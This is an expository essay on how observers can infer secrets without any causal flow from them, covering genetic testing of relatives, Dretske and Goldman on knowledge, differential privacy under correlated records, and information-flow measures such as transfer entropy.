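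A known constraint lets an observer work out a secret by elimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a 2 kg brick that breaks into two pieces when it falls. Anyone who weighs one piece at 1.2 kg knows that the other weighs 0.8 kg:

first piece + second piece = 2 kg.

If someone then filed down the second piece, the first would weigh the same, and the constraint would no longer hold. An enforced constraint is different. Suppose a hospital must have exactly one doctor on duty each night. If a manager moves one doctor's shift, another doctor's shift has to move too, so the first doctor's shift affects what a reader of the second doctor's diary sees.

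For the same reason, changing Bob's card has no effect on what Ann sees only if it happens after the envelopes are filled. If the person who filled them had chosen Bob's card first and given Ann the other one, a different choice would have changed what Ann saw.

This table gives the probability of each observation when the secret happens to be true, when it happens to be false, and when someone sets it from outside:

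| Secret | Observation | Secret true | Secret false | Secret set either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leading lady is ill | The leading man is ill | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| The man goes downtown | He announced the trip | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| The member is rich | He isn't famous | 0.90 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Bob's card is blue | Ann's card is red | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

### What a genetic test reveals about relatives

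Genetic testing for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder that usually appears in adulthood, raises these problems in practice. According to *Huntington's disease*, a clinical primer for hospital doctors, each child of an affected person has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the mutation. Fewer than 20 per cent of people at risk ask for a test before they have symptoms, mainly because no treatment changes the course of the disease. A person who gets tested may therefore have relatives who would rather not know.

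Kromberg and Wessels, in *Ethical issues and Huntington's disease*, discuss identical twins at 50 per cent risk, only one of whom sought testing. Identical twins develop from one fertilised egg, which is a common cause of both twins' genes, so a result for one is in effect a result for the other. If a future treatment repaired the gene in the untested twin, the other twin's result would stay the same.

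Heimler and Zanko (1995), in *Huntington disease*, describe a young man referred for testing who had a twin brother, but it was unknown whether the twins were identical. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they are, and the young man tests positive. If the twins are identical, the brother also has the mutation. If they are not, the brother's risk is still 50 per cent. The observer's probability that the brother has the mutation therefore rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

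A child's test can reveal a parent's status. *Recommendations for the predictive genetic test in Huntington's disease* (MacLeod, Tibben and colleagues, 2012) advises extreme care when a test would provide information about someone who hasn't asked for it. Its example is a person at 25 per cent risk who wants a test although the parent at risk doesn't want to know. If the disease runs only on that parent's side of the family, a positive result shows that the parent has the mutation.

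Unlike the twin's result, the child's result involves causal flow. The child inherited the mutation from the parent and would have tested negative if the parent had been born without it. Nobody sent a message, and the parent may not have known there was anything to reveal.

The parent's test can also reveal the child's status, but there is no causal flow from the secret, the child's genes, to the parent's result. If the parent's result is normal, the child can't have inherited the mutation from that parent. If the parent has two copies of the mutation, which is rare, the child must have inherited one. In both cases the observer predicts an effect from its cause, and changing the child's genes would not change the parent's result. The correlation between parent and child is the same whichever of them is tested, but the causal flow runs only from parent to child.

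MacLeod and colleagues also discuss testing a fetus when the parent at risk doesn't want to know. If the fetus has the mutation, the parent must have it too. If the result is normal, they write, the parent still doesn't know. They are right that a normal result doesn't settle the question, but it does lower the parent's probability of having the mutation from 50 to 33 per cent.

An older method, the *exclusion test*, avoids even this. The parent at risk has one copy of the relevant stretch of chromosome from the affected grandparent and one from the healthy grandparent. The test uses nearby DNA markers to identify which copy the fetus inherited, without checking either copy for the mutation. Which copy the fetus inherits is effectively random, and the parent's mutation status has no effect on it.

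| Test of the fetus | Result | Chance of this result | Probability that the parent has the mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | mutation | 25% | 100% |
| Direct | normal | 75% | 33% |
| Exclusion | affected grandparent's copy | 50% | 50% |
| Exclusion | healthy grandparent's copy | 50% | 50% |

*Guidelines for the molecular genetics predictive test in Huntington's disease* (1994) explains that the purpose was to let people rule out having affected children without changing their own 50 per cent risk. But a fetus with the affected grandparent's copy also has a 50 per cent risk, so a couple may end an unaffected pregnancy.

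When DNA from a crime scene doesn't match anyone in their database, police can search for partial matches, which may come from relatives. Such a search of California's database led Los Angeles police to the profile of Lonnie Franklin Jr.'s son. They arrested Franklin in 2010, and a jury later convicted him of the "Grim Sleeper" murders. If another man had committed the murders, the son's profile would have been the same, but the DNA from the crime scenes would have been different. So, like the key to the spy's tape, the profile on its own revealed nothing about the murders, but it helped police who already had the crime-scene DNA identify the killer.

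### Predicting an agent from its copy

Suppose a seller uses a program to bargain, and a buyer has a copy of it. At home, the buyer offers the copy £100, and it accepts. If the seller's program uses no random numbers and receives the same offer under the same conditions, it will accept as well:

copy's answer ← original program → seller's answer.

If the seller had stepped in and refused the offer, the copy would still have accepted it at home, so there is no causal flow from the seller's answer to what the buyer saw. As with the parent and child, though, whether there is flow depends on exactly what the secret is. If the secret is the rule that the program follows, there is flow, because the copy might have answered differently had the seller written a different rule before the buyer made the copy.

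A buyer who can read the program could work out its answer without running it. An ideal reasoner who knows the program and the offer would already be certain of the answer and gain no knowledge from the copy. A real buyer may be unable to do the calculation by hand, and would then learn something by running the program.

Random choices limit this kind of prediction. Suppose the program accepts £100 with probability 0.7, and each copy makes its own independent random choice. A buyer who knows this learns nothing about the seller's answer from running the copy. But if she doesn't know the probability, and thinks it is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, one acceptance by the copy raises her probability that the seller will accept from 50 to 82 per cent. However often she runs the copy, she can never be more than 90 per cent sure of the seller's answer.

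### Why an observation teaches one observer and not another

As the two buyers show, what an observer learns depends on what she already believes. If Ann thinks that someone tossed a separate coin to choose each card, finding a red card in her envelope tells her nothing about Bob's. If she later hears that there was one card of each colour, she learns Bob's card from a general statement about how someone filled the envelopes. (Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics, allows similar inferences from general facts.)

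Knowing more can also make an observation uninformative. A critic who knows that the actors ate tainted food already thinks the leading lady is 80 per cent likely to be ill, and learning that the leading man is ill doesn't change this. If the critic knows that the food was fine, the probability stays at 10 per cent. The leading man's illness is evidence about the leading lady's health only for someone who is unsure about the food.

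An observer's uncertainty can create a correlation between things that don't affect each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London, which have both risen over the past few centuries. An archivist who finds an undated note that records a high price for bread can infer that the note is probably recent, and therefore that the sea in Venice was probably high when it was written. An archivist who already knew the date would learn nothing more about the sea from the price of bread.

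So someone with a secret can't tell how much an observation will reveal by looking only at what affected it. Bob's card is equally well sealed whether or not Ann knows how the envelopes were filled, but if she does know, his card is not a secret from her.

### Does knowledge require a causal link?

The philosopher Fred Dretske made the observer's prior knowledge part of his definition of information. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), information depends on how events are related, and a signal carries the information that something is the case if

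P(it is the case | the signal and what the receiver already knows) = 1,

while the probability given only what the receiver already knows is less than 1. This definition doesn't require the fact to cause the signal, so Ann's red card carries the information that Bob's is blue. Dretske accepted such cases and called the link between the two a "ghost channel". His standard is strict in another way, because it requires certainty. The leading man's illness therefore doesn't carry the information that the leading lady is ill.

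Dretske defined knowledge as belief caused by information. The signal must cause the belief, but the fact doesn't have to cause the signal.

Goldman requires a causal connection between the fact and the belief, but the fact doesn't have to cause the belief. If it did, knowledge of the future would require causes to work backwards in time. A common cause of both is enough, which he calls Pattern 2. For instance, he can know that smoke came out of his chimney last night because he remembers the fire in his fireplace, which caused both the smoke and his belief. He also requires the believer to have correctly inferred the important steps in this causal history.

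One of his examples shows how an intervention can destroy this kind of knowledge. After announcing his trip, the man decides to stay at home. On Monday, kidnappers force him downtown at gunpoint. His friend's belief turns out to be true, but Goldman denies that she knew he would go, because his original intention didn't lead to the trip. The kidnapping works like an intervention because it sets the man's whereabouts from outside and cuts them off from their usual cause. It doesn't change the announcement, so the friend is right only by luck. If she had received a live report of his whereabouts, the report would have changed with them, and she would still have known where he was.

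The definition of knowledge gain used so far is weaker than Goldman's, and it counts the change in the friend's probability on Sunday whatever happens on Monday.

Goldman and Dretske may disagree about the detective and the bridge. Suppose the islander was ill on Tuesday and would have stayed at home even if the bridge had been open. Assuming there was no other way across, the log still rules out that he slept in town, so by Dretske's definition it carries the information that he didn't. Goldman would need the closure to be a cause of his staying away, and it seems to have made no difference. But Goldman allows for redundant causes. He argues that a fifth leg put under a table that already stands on four also becomes a cause of the table's not falling. Perhaps the closed bridge was a redundant cause too. It seems right that the detective knew where the man slept, and Dretske's definition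 has the advantage of giving this result without settling what counts as a cause.

Reichenbach's *common cause principle*, which concerns correlations rather than knowledge, states that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause. Once we take into account whether the common cause occurred, the correlation disappears, as it did for the critic who knew about the food. In *The Common Cause Principle*, Hofer-Szabó quotes Reichenbach's example of two lamps that go out at the same moment. We suspect a blown fuse because both bulbs are unlikely to have burned out at once.

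The principle explains why correlations exist, but the common cause need not have operated on every occasion. When both actors are ill, there is an 88 per cent chance that the food was tainted. In the other 12 per cent of cases, they fell ill separately. If a critic correctly infers on one of those nights that the leading lady is ill, the inference is reasonable, but by Goldman's standard the critic doesn't know that she is ill.

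Bob's card, the untested twin's genes and the seller's answer had no effect on what the observer saw, but in each case something earlier (the shuffle, the egg or the original program) affected both the secret and the observation. Under the principle, even when a secret has no effect on the observation that reveals it, the two usually share a causal history.

The archivist's inference about Venice is one possible exception to Reichenbach's principle, since it requires only that two unrelated quantities have both risen over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry answers that a correlation between two such trends isn't a probabilistic correlation in the sense Reichenbach meant. His principle may therefore hold, but the archivist still learns something from the correlation.

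The brick is a harder case if chance alone determines where it breaks. The weights of the pieces are still perfectly correlated, but no earlier event determined them, so none can account for the correlation. Quantum mechanics raises a similar problem with measurements on pairs of *entangled* particles, whose results can be correlated even when the particles are far apart. Physicists and philosophers have proved that no common cause satisfying certain conditions could explain these correlations. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, nobody can test some of those conditions directly, so the results don't strictly refute Reichenbach. The entry also reports that one can always add hidden common causes to an ordinary probability model, so the bare claim that some common cause exists can't be refuted. Even in these cases, the two correlated things typically share a past, since the pieces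 came from one brick and experimenters usually produce entangled particles together.

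## Why does differential privacy limit causal effects but not inference?

A hospital that publishes how many of its patients have cancer wants readers to learn something from the figure. It can't aim for perfect secrecy, because a figure that had nothing to do with the patients' records would be useless. *Differential privacy* instead limits how much difference any one record can make. Let A be the procedure, including its random choices, that turns a database into a published output. A is ε-differentially private if

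P(A(D)=o) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′)=o)

for every output o and every two databases D and D′ that differ in only one record.

The number ε (epsilon) sets how strict the requirement is. If ε = 0.1, changing one record can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. If ε = 0, no record affects the distribution of outputs, so the hospital would publish noise drawn from the same distribution whatever its database contained.

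To meet the requirement, the hospital can add random noise to the count. The usual choice is Laplace noise, in which the probability density of an error x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b). One patient changes the count by at most 1, so the hospital sets b to 1/ε, which is 10 here. The published figure is off by 10 patients on average, which is enough to hide any one patient but hardly matters in a count of 3,000.

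### Why a useful statistic can't prevent all inference

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a more ambitious goal, that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork (2006) shows in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can achieve this. In her example, people's exact heights are highly sensitive, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. An adversary hears that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The tip is of little use by itself, but if the database gives the average as 5 feet 6 inches, the adversary learns that Gross is 5 feet 4.

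Gross doesn't have to be in the database for this to work. Her height affected the tip, because someone must have compared her with the average, but it didn't affect the average. The average therefore plays the same role as the key that the spy found in the embassy's rubbish.

Dwork's general proof, developed with Moni Naor, uses a one-time pad. Suppose an informant knows the whole database, and so knows roughly what answers it will publish. The informant turns those answers into a string of almost random bits r, picks a private fact y about some patient, and gives the adversary y ⊕ r. The adversary can recover y only by computing r from the published answers. This works for any database whose answers are unpredictable enough beforehand, even if it adds some noise to them.

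Encryption avoids the problem because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. A statistical database has no such division because the adversary is one of its intended readers.

An observer may not need a tip about a particular person. Suppose a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises the premium of a man it knows to be a smoker. He never took part in the study, so his health had no effect on its results. Preventing the insurer's inference would have required keeping everyone from learning that smoking causes cancer.

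Differential privacy guarantees this man only that joining the study would have made little difference to his premium. If ε is 0.1 and the chance of the insurer raising his premium is 50 per cent without his record, the chance with his record is between about 45 and 55 per cent. In Dwork's words, if a harmful disclosure occurs, "it will not be the presence of her data that causes it".

### What happens when records are correlated

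Kifer and Machanavajjhala objected in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011) that this assurance can be much weaker than people expect. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2025) retells one of their examples. Bob is in a medical database, and a sensitive fact about him has a value j between 1 and k. In the population the database comes from, the number of cancer patients is j × 10,000. An adversary who knows this asks for the number of cancer patients and receives it with Laplace noise of scale b = 10 added.

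If the answer is 30,004, Bob's value is almost certainly 3. The noise would mislead the adversary only if it exceeded 5,000, which has a probability of e^−500. Yet the procedure is 0.1-differentially private, because altering Bob's record alone would change the count by at most 1.

The example is artificial, but relatives often have similar medical records. Dwork's definition also implies a limit for groups: if c records change together, the probability of an output can change by a factor of at most e^(cε). Suppose ten relatives either all have a genetic condition or all lack it, and each contributes a record. An observer who thinks the two possibilities equally likely can become at most 73 per cent sure from the output if ε is 0.1:

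| Matching records | Largest factor | Largest probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e^0.1 = 1.105 | 52.5% |
| 2 | e^0.2 = 1.221 | 55.0% |
| 10 | e^1 = 2.718 | 73.1% |
| 100 | e^10 ≈ 22,000 | 99.995% |

Dwork expected the protection to fail for large groups, since statistics are published to inform people about large groups. Kifer and Machanavajjhala wanted a privacy definition to hide all evidence that a person took part in the process that produced the data. They argued that a person's own record contains all of this evidence only if the records are independent. Several later papers went further and claimed that differential privacy assumes independent records, while others claimed that it assumes an adversary who already knows every record but one. Its defenders replied that it makes neither assumption.

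### Ada and her son Byron

Tschantz, Sen and Datta, in *SoK: Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2020), trace the dispute to two different meanings of "changing a record". Their paper extends the earlier causal account of noninterference from having no effect to having a small one. In their example, Ada and her son Byron are thinking about joining a differentially private survey about a genetic disease. The causal diagram looks like this:

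```
Ada's status  ──→  Byron's status      others' statuses
     │                   │                    │
     ↓                   ↓                    ↓
Ada's record       Byron's record       others' records
     │                   │                    │
     └────────────→ survey output ←───────────┘
```

Ada's genes affect Byron's, but not the other way round. A person's record is also distinct from their status, because people can lie on a survey or withdraw from it. If Ada lies, her record changes, but her genes and Byron's record stay the same.

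Suppose a scientist tossed a coin to decide whether Byron gets the disease. His status would then affect the output only through his own record, so the effect would be at most ε (meaning a factor of e^ε). If the scientist did the same to Ada, her status would affect the output through both her record and Byron's, so the effect could be as large as 2ε. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, notes that the effect could reach nε if her status affected all n participants.

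Now suppose that nobody intervenes, and we simply learn that Byron has the disease. Ada probably has it too, so we should expect two positive records instead of one. If their statuses always match and nobody else's is related to theirs, the possible changes are:

| Comparison | Largest factor | With ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters Byron's record | e^ε | 1.105 |
| Someone alters Byron's status | e^ε | 1.105 |
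| Someone alters Ada's status | e^(2ε) | 1.221 |
| We learn Byron's status | e^(2ε) | 1.221 |

Byron's status has an effect of at most ε on the output, but the output can reveal twice that much about his status. The extra evidence comes from Ada's record, which his status doesn't affect. Her status is a cause of both records, just as the tainted food made both actors ill.

### Why the bound survives intervention but not observation

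The reason is visible in the formulas for the two kinds of change. Let Dᵢ be one person's record, and let x stand for any possible set of records for everyone else. Then

P(O=o | do(Dᵢ=d)) = the sum over x of P(x) · P(A(d, x)=o)

P(O=o | Dᵢ=d) = the sum over x of P(x | Dᵢ=d) · P(A(d, x)=o).

Differential privacy limits how much the last factor in each term can change when d changes. In the first formula, the weights P(x) stay the same because altering one record doesn't alter the others, so the sum changes by a factor of at most e^ε. In the second formula, the weights P(x | Dᵢ=d) can also change, because one person's record can be evidence about other people's. If the records are independent, these weights equal P(x) and the two formulas are the same.

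Tschantz and colleagues compare several definitions that researchers have proposed, or might mistake, for differential privacy. Each of them requires the probability of every output to stay within a factor of e^ε when one record changes. They differ in whether we observe the records or set them, and in which populations the requirement covers:

| What we do | Populations covered | Compared with differential privacy |
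|---|---|---|
| Observe every record | all | equivalent |
| Observe only the record that changes | all | stronger |
| Observe only the record that changes | all with independent records | equivalent |
| Set every record | any one | equivalent |
| Set only the record that changes | one particular population | weaker |
| Set only the record that changes | all | equivalent |

The first and third rows show why some researchers thought that differential privacy makes hidden assumptions. To limit what an observer can learn about one record, we have to assume either that the observer knows all the other records or that the records are independent. The last row needs neither assumption. The researchers who said that differential privacy requires independence were therefore wrong about the definition, although they were right that the conclusion they wanted to draw from it needs an extra assumption.

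The fifth row is weaker because it can miss privacy failures that depend on values absent from the population. Suppose records can be 0, 1 or 2, but nobody in this population ever has a 2. A procedure for two people could protect privacy except when both records are 2. Setting one record to 2 wouldn't expose the failure, because the other record would still be 0 or 1.

Protection against an observer who knows every record but one doesn't always work against observers who know less, even though researchers often call the first observer a "strong adversary". An observer who doesn't know Ada's record can learn about Byron from what both her record and his contribute to the output. Someone who already knows Ada's record learns nothing about Byron from its contribution.

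In medical statistics, relative risk is the ratio of an outcome's probability under one treatment to its probability under another. Differential privacy limits the same ratio, with a person's record in place of the treatment. We can then ask which variable's effect we want to limit. In another example from Kifer and Machanavajjhala, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two become friends on it. Their friendship isn't part of Bob's record, but it wouldn't exist without him. If the network protects only Bob's own links, it doesn't limit this effect. Unlike the example with cancer patients, this is a causal objection to differential privacy, and Tschantz and colleagues suggest addressing it by limiting the effect of Bob's decision to join.

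Adding up such effects also requires a judgement. In the survey, Ada's status has an effect of up to 2ε and Byron's up to ε, for a total of 3ε. But a scientist who altered both at once could change the output by only 2ε, because Ada's effect through Byron would not count separately from Byron's own. Tschantz and colleagues prefer the total when the variables belong to different people, since each person loses some privacy. They prefer the joint effect when the variables describe one person, such as weight and waist size.

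### Secrets about you and secrets from you

The mathematics doesn't determine what privacy should promise. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, distinguishes between secrets "about you" and secrets "from you". Byron's genes are a secret about him, but he can't control who else has similar ones. Differential privacy protects his survey answer, which is a secret from him that he can withhold. According to Tschantz and colleagues, McSherry doubts that people should expect privacy for every fact about them, because preventing all inferences about such facts would also prevent scientific progress. He suggests that they should perhaps expect it only for data they own.

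His position fits Ada and Byron's decision. If the survey's results would be almost the same without them, they lose little by joining, but they may still have good reason to object to the survey. Tschantz and colleagues give the example of a neural network that Wang and Kosinski trained to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Even if its designers had used differential privacy, anyone with the network and a photograph could still predict the sexual orientation of the person in it, whether or not that person had contributed training data. Someone who feared this would gain almost nothing by refusing alone and would have to persuade the other participants to refuse too. Tschantz and colleagues therefore consider the causal view useful for one person's choice and the associative view useful for the participants as a group.

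Kifer and Machanavajjhala's *Pufferfish* framework (2012) aims to limit the inference itself. The designer of a database specifies which facts are secret and which populations an adversary might think the data came from. Slides from the National Academies describe definitions of this kind as comparing the probability of an output if the secret is true with its probability if the secret is false. If the two probabilities stay within a factor of e^ε of each other for every specified population, the output can't change the adversary's odds by more than that factor. Ada's record then counts as evidence about Byron, as he might want.

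The designer has to choose the populations, and the guarantee fails if the real one isn't among them. Adding more populations makes the guarantee safer but requires more noise. If Bob's sensitive value can be anything from 1 to 5, the number of cancer patients ranges from 10,000 to 50,000. Hiding his value with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 would require a b of about 400,000, which would make the count useless. If the designer included every conceivable population, the same thing would happen to every useful statistic. For the ten relatives, b would only have to rise from 10 to 100, which might be acceptable in a count of 3,000.

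*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes this simple method of multiplying the noise by the number of correlated records, and *dependent differential privacy*, which adjusts the noise more finely. Both require the designer to know something about the correlations. *Correlated-Sequence Differential Privacy* (2025), which proposes an alternative, objects that the noise in such methods grows roughly in proportion to the length of a data stream. It also describes Pufferfish's calculations as *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method can do them efficiently in general, and says this has limited existing implementations to very small releases.

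Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2014) took a third approach, which Tschantz and colleagues summarise. Instead of comparing an adversary's beliefs before and after the release, they compare two sets of beliefs that the adversary might have *afterwards*:

P(D=d | O=o, B) and P(D=d | O=o, do(Dᵢ=d′), B).

Here B is what the adversary already knew. The first expression gives the adversary's beliefs if the calculation used person i's real record, and the second gives them if someone replaced that record. Differential privacy keeps the two close whatever B is, although the proof gives a somewhat larger value of ε.

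This guarantee about knowledge needs no assumption of independence, but it doesn't limit how much the adversary learns. An adversary who sees 30,004 would conclude that Bob's value is 3 whether or not someone had replaced his record. The comparison shows only that Bob's record made no real difference to what the adversary learned. That may be all Bob needs to know to decide whether to take part, but it won't help him keep the value secret.

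### Recent work on correlated records

Saeidian and colleagues replaced the earlier examples with a general proof. They use a measure called *pointwise maximal leakage*, which for a secret X and an output y is

ℓ(X → y) = log of the largest value of P(X=x | y) / P(X=x).

This measure is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the output raises the probability of any value of the secret. If all records are independent, differential privacy is equivalent to keeping the measure at or below ε for each record. If records are dependent, a differentially private procedure can leak almost as much about a record as publishing it would.

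The proof uses a database of zeros and ones that publishes its fraction of ones with Laplace noise added. Suppose the first record is 0 with probability 0.1. Half the time, 100 other records all copy it, and otherwise every other pattern of those records is equally likely. With ε = 0.1, an observer who sees a published fraction of zero or less (possible because of the noise) becomes 94 per cent sure that the first record is 0. Such an output appears only about 3 per cent of the time, but the measure is designed to capture the worst case. With more records, the observer's confidence approaches certainty.

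Saeidian and colleagues acknowledge that correlations this strong may seem pathological, but they show that the result still holds if the chance of copying shrinks as the database grows, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. They warn that differential privacy could create a false sense of security. Their result is consistent with the causal account, because altering the first record alone would change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.105.

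Researchers still describe the guarantee differently when records are correlated. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025) considers the original guarantee meaningful only for independent records. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* says it holds whatever the correlations, but is less meaningful in practice for people such as relatives. The second description is more accurate, because the guarantee about Byron's record still holds when Ada takes part.

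The causal approach also has a weakness, which the PhD thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* demonstrates with an example from the computer scientist Adam Smith. Suppose every record in a database appears three times. A procedure corrects any record that doesn't match its two copies, then publishes the whole database. If someone alters one record, the procedure restores it, so the output doesn't change. The procedure therefore passes a causal test for this population even though it reveals every record.

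The mechanism in this example isn't differentially private, because altering a record would change the output in a database without copies. The example fits the fifth row of the table above, where the requirement covers only one population. Designers sometimes limit the requirement to certain populations because they want to rely on what an adversary doesn't know. Testing one record at a time can then miss a leak if other records contain the same information.

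A causal test can also be too strict. The thesis describes a database of whole numbers in which each record appears twice, so the sum of the records is always even. If someone altered only one copy of a record, the sum could become odd, and anyone who saw it would know that something had changed. Publishing the sum therefore fails the causal test, although such an alteration never occurs naturally and the sum may reveal very little about any one record.

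The thesis proposes separating the secret from whatever the adversary already knows, so that the two are independent, and argues that the causal and associative tests then agree. Suppose couples vote in a referendum and usually vote the same way. A designer who wants to protect one partner's vote can treat the couple's two votes as a single secret, or can allow the adversary to know how the first partner voted and protect only whether the second partner agreed. The second option leaves more room for useful statistics, but anyone who knows the first vote and that couples usually agree can already make a good guess at the other.

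## How do numerical measures of information flow score these cases?

Differential privacy limits how much a record can affect an output. Researchers who study brains, cell networks and other complex systems usually want to measure, in bits, how much information actually flows from one part to another. They can use several measures, which give different results for some of the cases described so far.

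The oldest measure is mutual information. In *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, Ay (2020) points out that mutual information measures causal flow when the target depends only on the source and on noise that is independent of the source. But it is symmetric, so a thermometer provides as much information about the weather as the weather does about the thermometer. Ay explains that we can always use Bayes' rule to reverse the probabilities, and then imagine a mechanism that produces the weather from the reading. He calls this mechanism a "ghost channel", and mutual information also measures the flow through it.

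### Transfer entropy

In 2000 Thomas Schreiber proposed a measure with a direction, *transfer entropy*. For two series of values X and Y that develop over time, it is

T(X → Y) = I(Yₜ ; past of X | past of Y).

Transfer entropy from X to Y measures how much better one can predict Y's next value from the pasts of both X and Y than from Y's past alone. Because mutual information is symmetric, transfer entropy also measures how much someone who has watched Y all along learns about X's past from Y's next value.

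James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, use two systems built from XOR to argue that transfer entropy doesn't measure flow. In the first, X is a fresh fair coin toss at every step, and Y combines the last toss with its own last value:

Yₜ = Xₜ₋₁ ⊕ Yₜ₋₁.

The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, but neither X's past nor Y's past alone helps predict Yₜ. If we started with X's past, we could equally credit the whole bit to Y's past. James and colleagues count information as flowing from X only if its cause lies solely in X's past, so they conclude that transfer entropy overestimates the flow here.

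The second system has three series. X and Y are both fresh coin tosses, and

Zₜ = Xₜ₋₁ ⊕ Yₜ₋₁.

This is a one-time pad with a new key at every step. The transfer entropies from X to Z and from Y to Z are both 0, although X and Y both affect Z. A variant called *causation entropy* also conditions on the past of the third series. It gives 1 bit from X and 1 bit from Y, together twice the information in Zₜ.

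James and colleagues trace both problems to the belief that conditioning on a variable subtracts its influence. They divide what two sources reveal about a target into information that only one source provides (*unique*), information that each provides separately (*redundant*), and information that appears only when someone has both (*synergistic*). Then

I(X₁; Y) = unique to X₁ + redundant
I(X₁; Y | X₂) = unique to X₁ + synergistic.

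Conditioning therefore removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic part. The cook's report and the ministry's broadcast were redundant, while the spy's tape and the key were synergistic. James and colleagues suggest that the unique part might be a good measure of flow, but researchers haven't agreed on how to calculate it.

Their criticism is fair if the aim is to assign information to a source. It doesn't apply to transfer entropy as a measure of learning, and they say they don't object to that use. In the first system, someone who saw Y's previous value can XOR it with the new value to get X's toss, so she learns 1 bit.

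### Why prediction and causal effect differ

*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, by Lizier and Prokopenko, distinguishes how much knowing the source's state helps to predict the target's next state from how much changing the source's state would alter that next state. They compare the two in a *cellular automaton*, a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state based on its current state and those of its two neighbours.

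Under the cellular automaton rule studied, most of the row settles into a background pattern that repeats every few steps, and small structures called gliders travel across it. In the background, transfer entropy between neighbours is close to zero because a cell's own past is enough to predict its next state. But changing a neighbour would still change the cell, so the causal effect is about as strong there as in the gliders. Transfer entropy is high only where a glider arrives and breaks the pattern.

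The averages, for influence one cell to the right, depend heavily on how much of the past the measure takes into account:

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, given the cell's last 16 states | 0.080 bits |
| The same, given the other neighbour as well | 0.193 bits |
| Transfer entropy, given only the cell's last state and the other neighbour | 0.521 bits |
| Causal effect (the interventional measure defined below) | 0.523 bits |

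An observer with a long memory can predict the background and so learns little from each new state. With a memory of one step, transfer entropy comes close to the causal effect. Lizier and Prokopenko therefore suggest this short-memory version as a substitute when nobody can intervene, but it can fail if important combinations of states never occur. They also found positive transfer entropy between cells two places apart in a single step, although no influence can travel that fast in this automaton. It was positive because the distant cell was correlated with one that did have an effect.

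Ay gives a case in which transfer entropy disappears just as the effect becomes complete. Imagine a switch and a lamp that each have two states. Every minute, both change to the opposite of the switch's last state, and each does so correctly with the same probability. The lamp's own last state has no effect on it. Ay's formulas give the following values:

| Probability of responding correctly | Transfer entropy from switch to lamp, at most | Mutual information between the switch and the lamp's next state |
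|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.33 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 0.11 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 100% | 0 | 1 bit |

At 100 per cent, the switch alone determines the lamp. But the lamp and the switch are then always in the same state, so anyone who saw the lamp a minute ago already knows what it will do, and seeing the switch as well wouldn't improve the prediction.

### Information flow under intervention

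Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, replace observation with intervention. Their *information flow* from S to O is

I(S → O) = the sum over s and o of P(s) · P(o | do(s)) · log₂ [ P(o | do(s)) / P*(o) ],

where P*(o) is the average of P(o | do(s)) over the secret's ordinary distribution. As *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) explains, this is the mutual information that would result if someone set the source at random. For a secret that can take either value, the flow is zero exactly when there is no distributional effect.

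One can also set other variables Z by intervention, calculate the flow at each setting, and average the results to get I(S → O | do(Z)). *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) interprets the flow without Z set as the total effect of the source, and the flow with Z set as the effect that remains when the routes through Z are blocked.

Ay and Polani compare their approach to putting dye in a river to see where the water goes. The comparison has limits, because blocking a route can increase the flow of information. In one of their examples, W is a fair coin toss, X and Y copy it, and Z = X ⊕ Y, which is always 0. The flow from W to Z is 0, but it rises to 1 bit if someone sets Y to a fixed value. The household that hid its guest with a battery had the same structure, because the meter readings didn't reveal the guest until someone interfered with the battery.

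Two systems can look identical from outside but differ in information flow. For example, two signs, one showing 0 and the other 1, might swap values every minute, either because each copies the other's last value or because each flips its own. The transfer entropy between the signs is 0 in both cases, because a sign's own past predicts its next value. The information flow between them at the first swap is 1 bit if they copy each other and 0 if each flips its own value.

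An analyst who only watches the signs can't tell which number is right. Watching is enough when the source's effect on the target is the only connection between them. This is true of the model studied in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020), where information flow equals ordinary mutual information.

*Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) discusses another causal version of mutual information, *causal information gain*, which measures how far intervening on the source reduces uncertainty about the target. In the example with W, Z is always 0, so there is no uncertainty to reduce. Setting X turns Z into a coin toss, so the causal information gain from X to Z is −1 bit, while the information flow is 0.

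### Counting only what the target uses

Ay's measure of 2020 doesn't imagine an experiment. It keeps the observed probabilities but ignores any distinction between values of the source that the target doesn't respond to. For a source X, another input Y and a target Z, the calculation has three steps:

1. Fix Y at some value, and group together the values of X that give Z the same probabilities.
2. Repeat this for every value of Y. Two values of X stay in the same group only if they were together every time.
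3. Calculate the mutual information between Z and the group that X belongs to.

In symbols, if A(x) is the group containing x,

I(X → Z) = the sum over x and z of P(x) · P(z | A(x)) · log₂ [ P(z | A(x)) / P(z) ].

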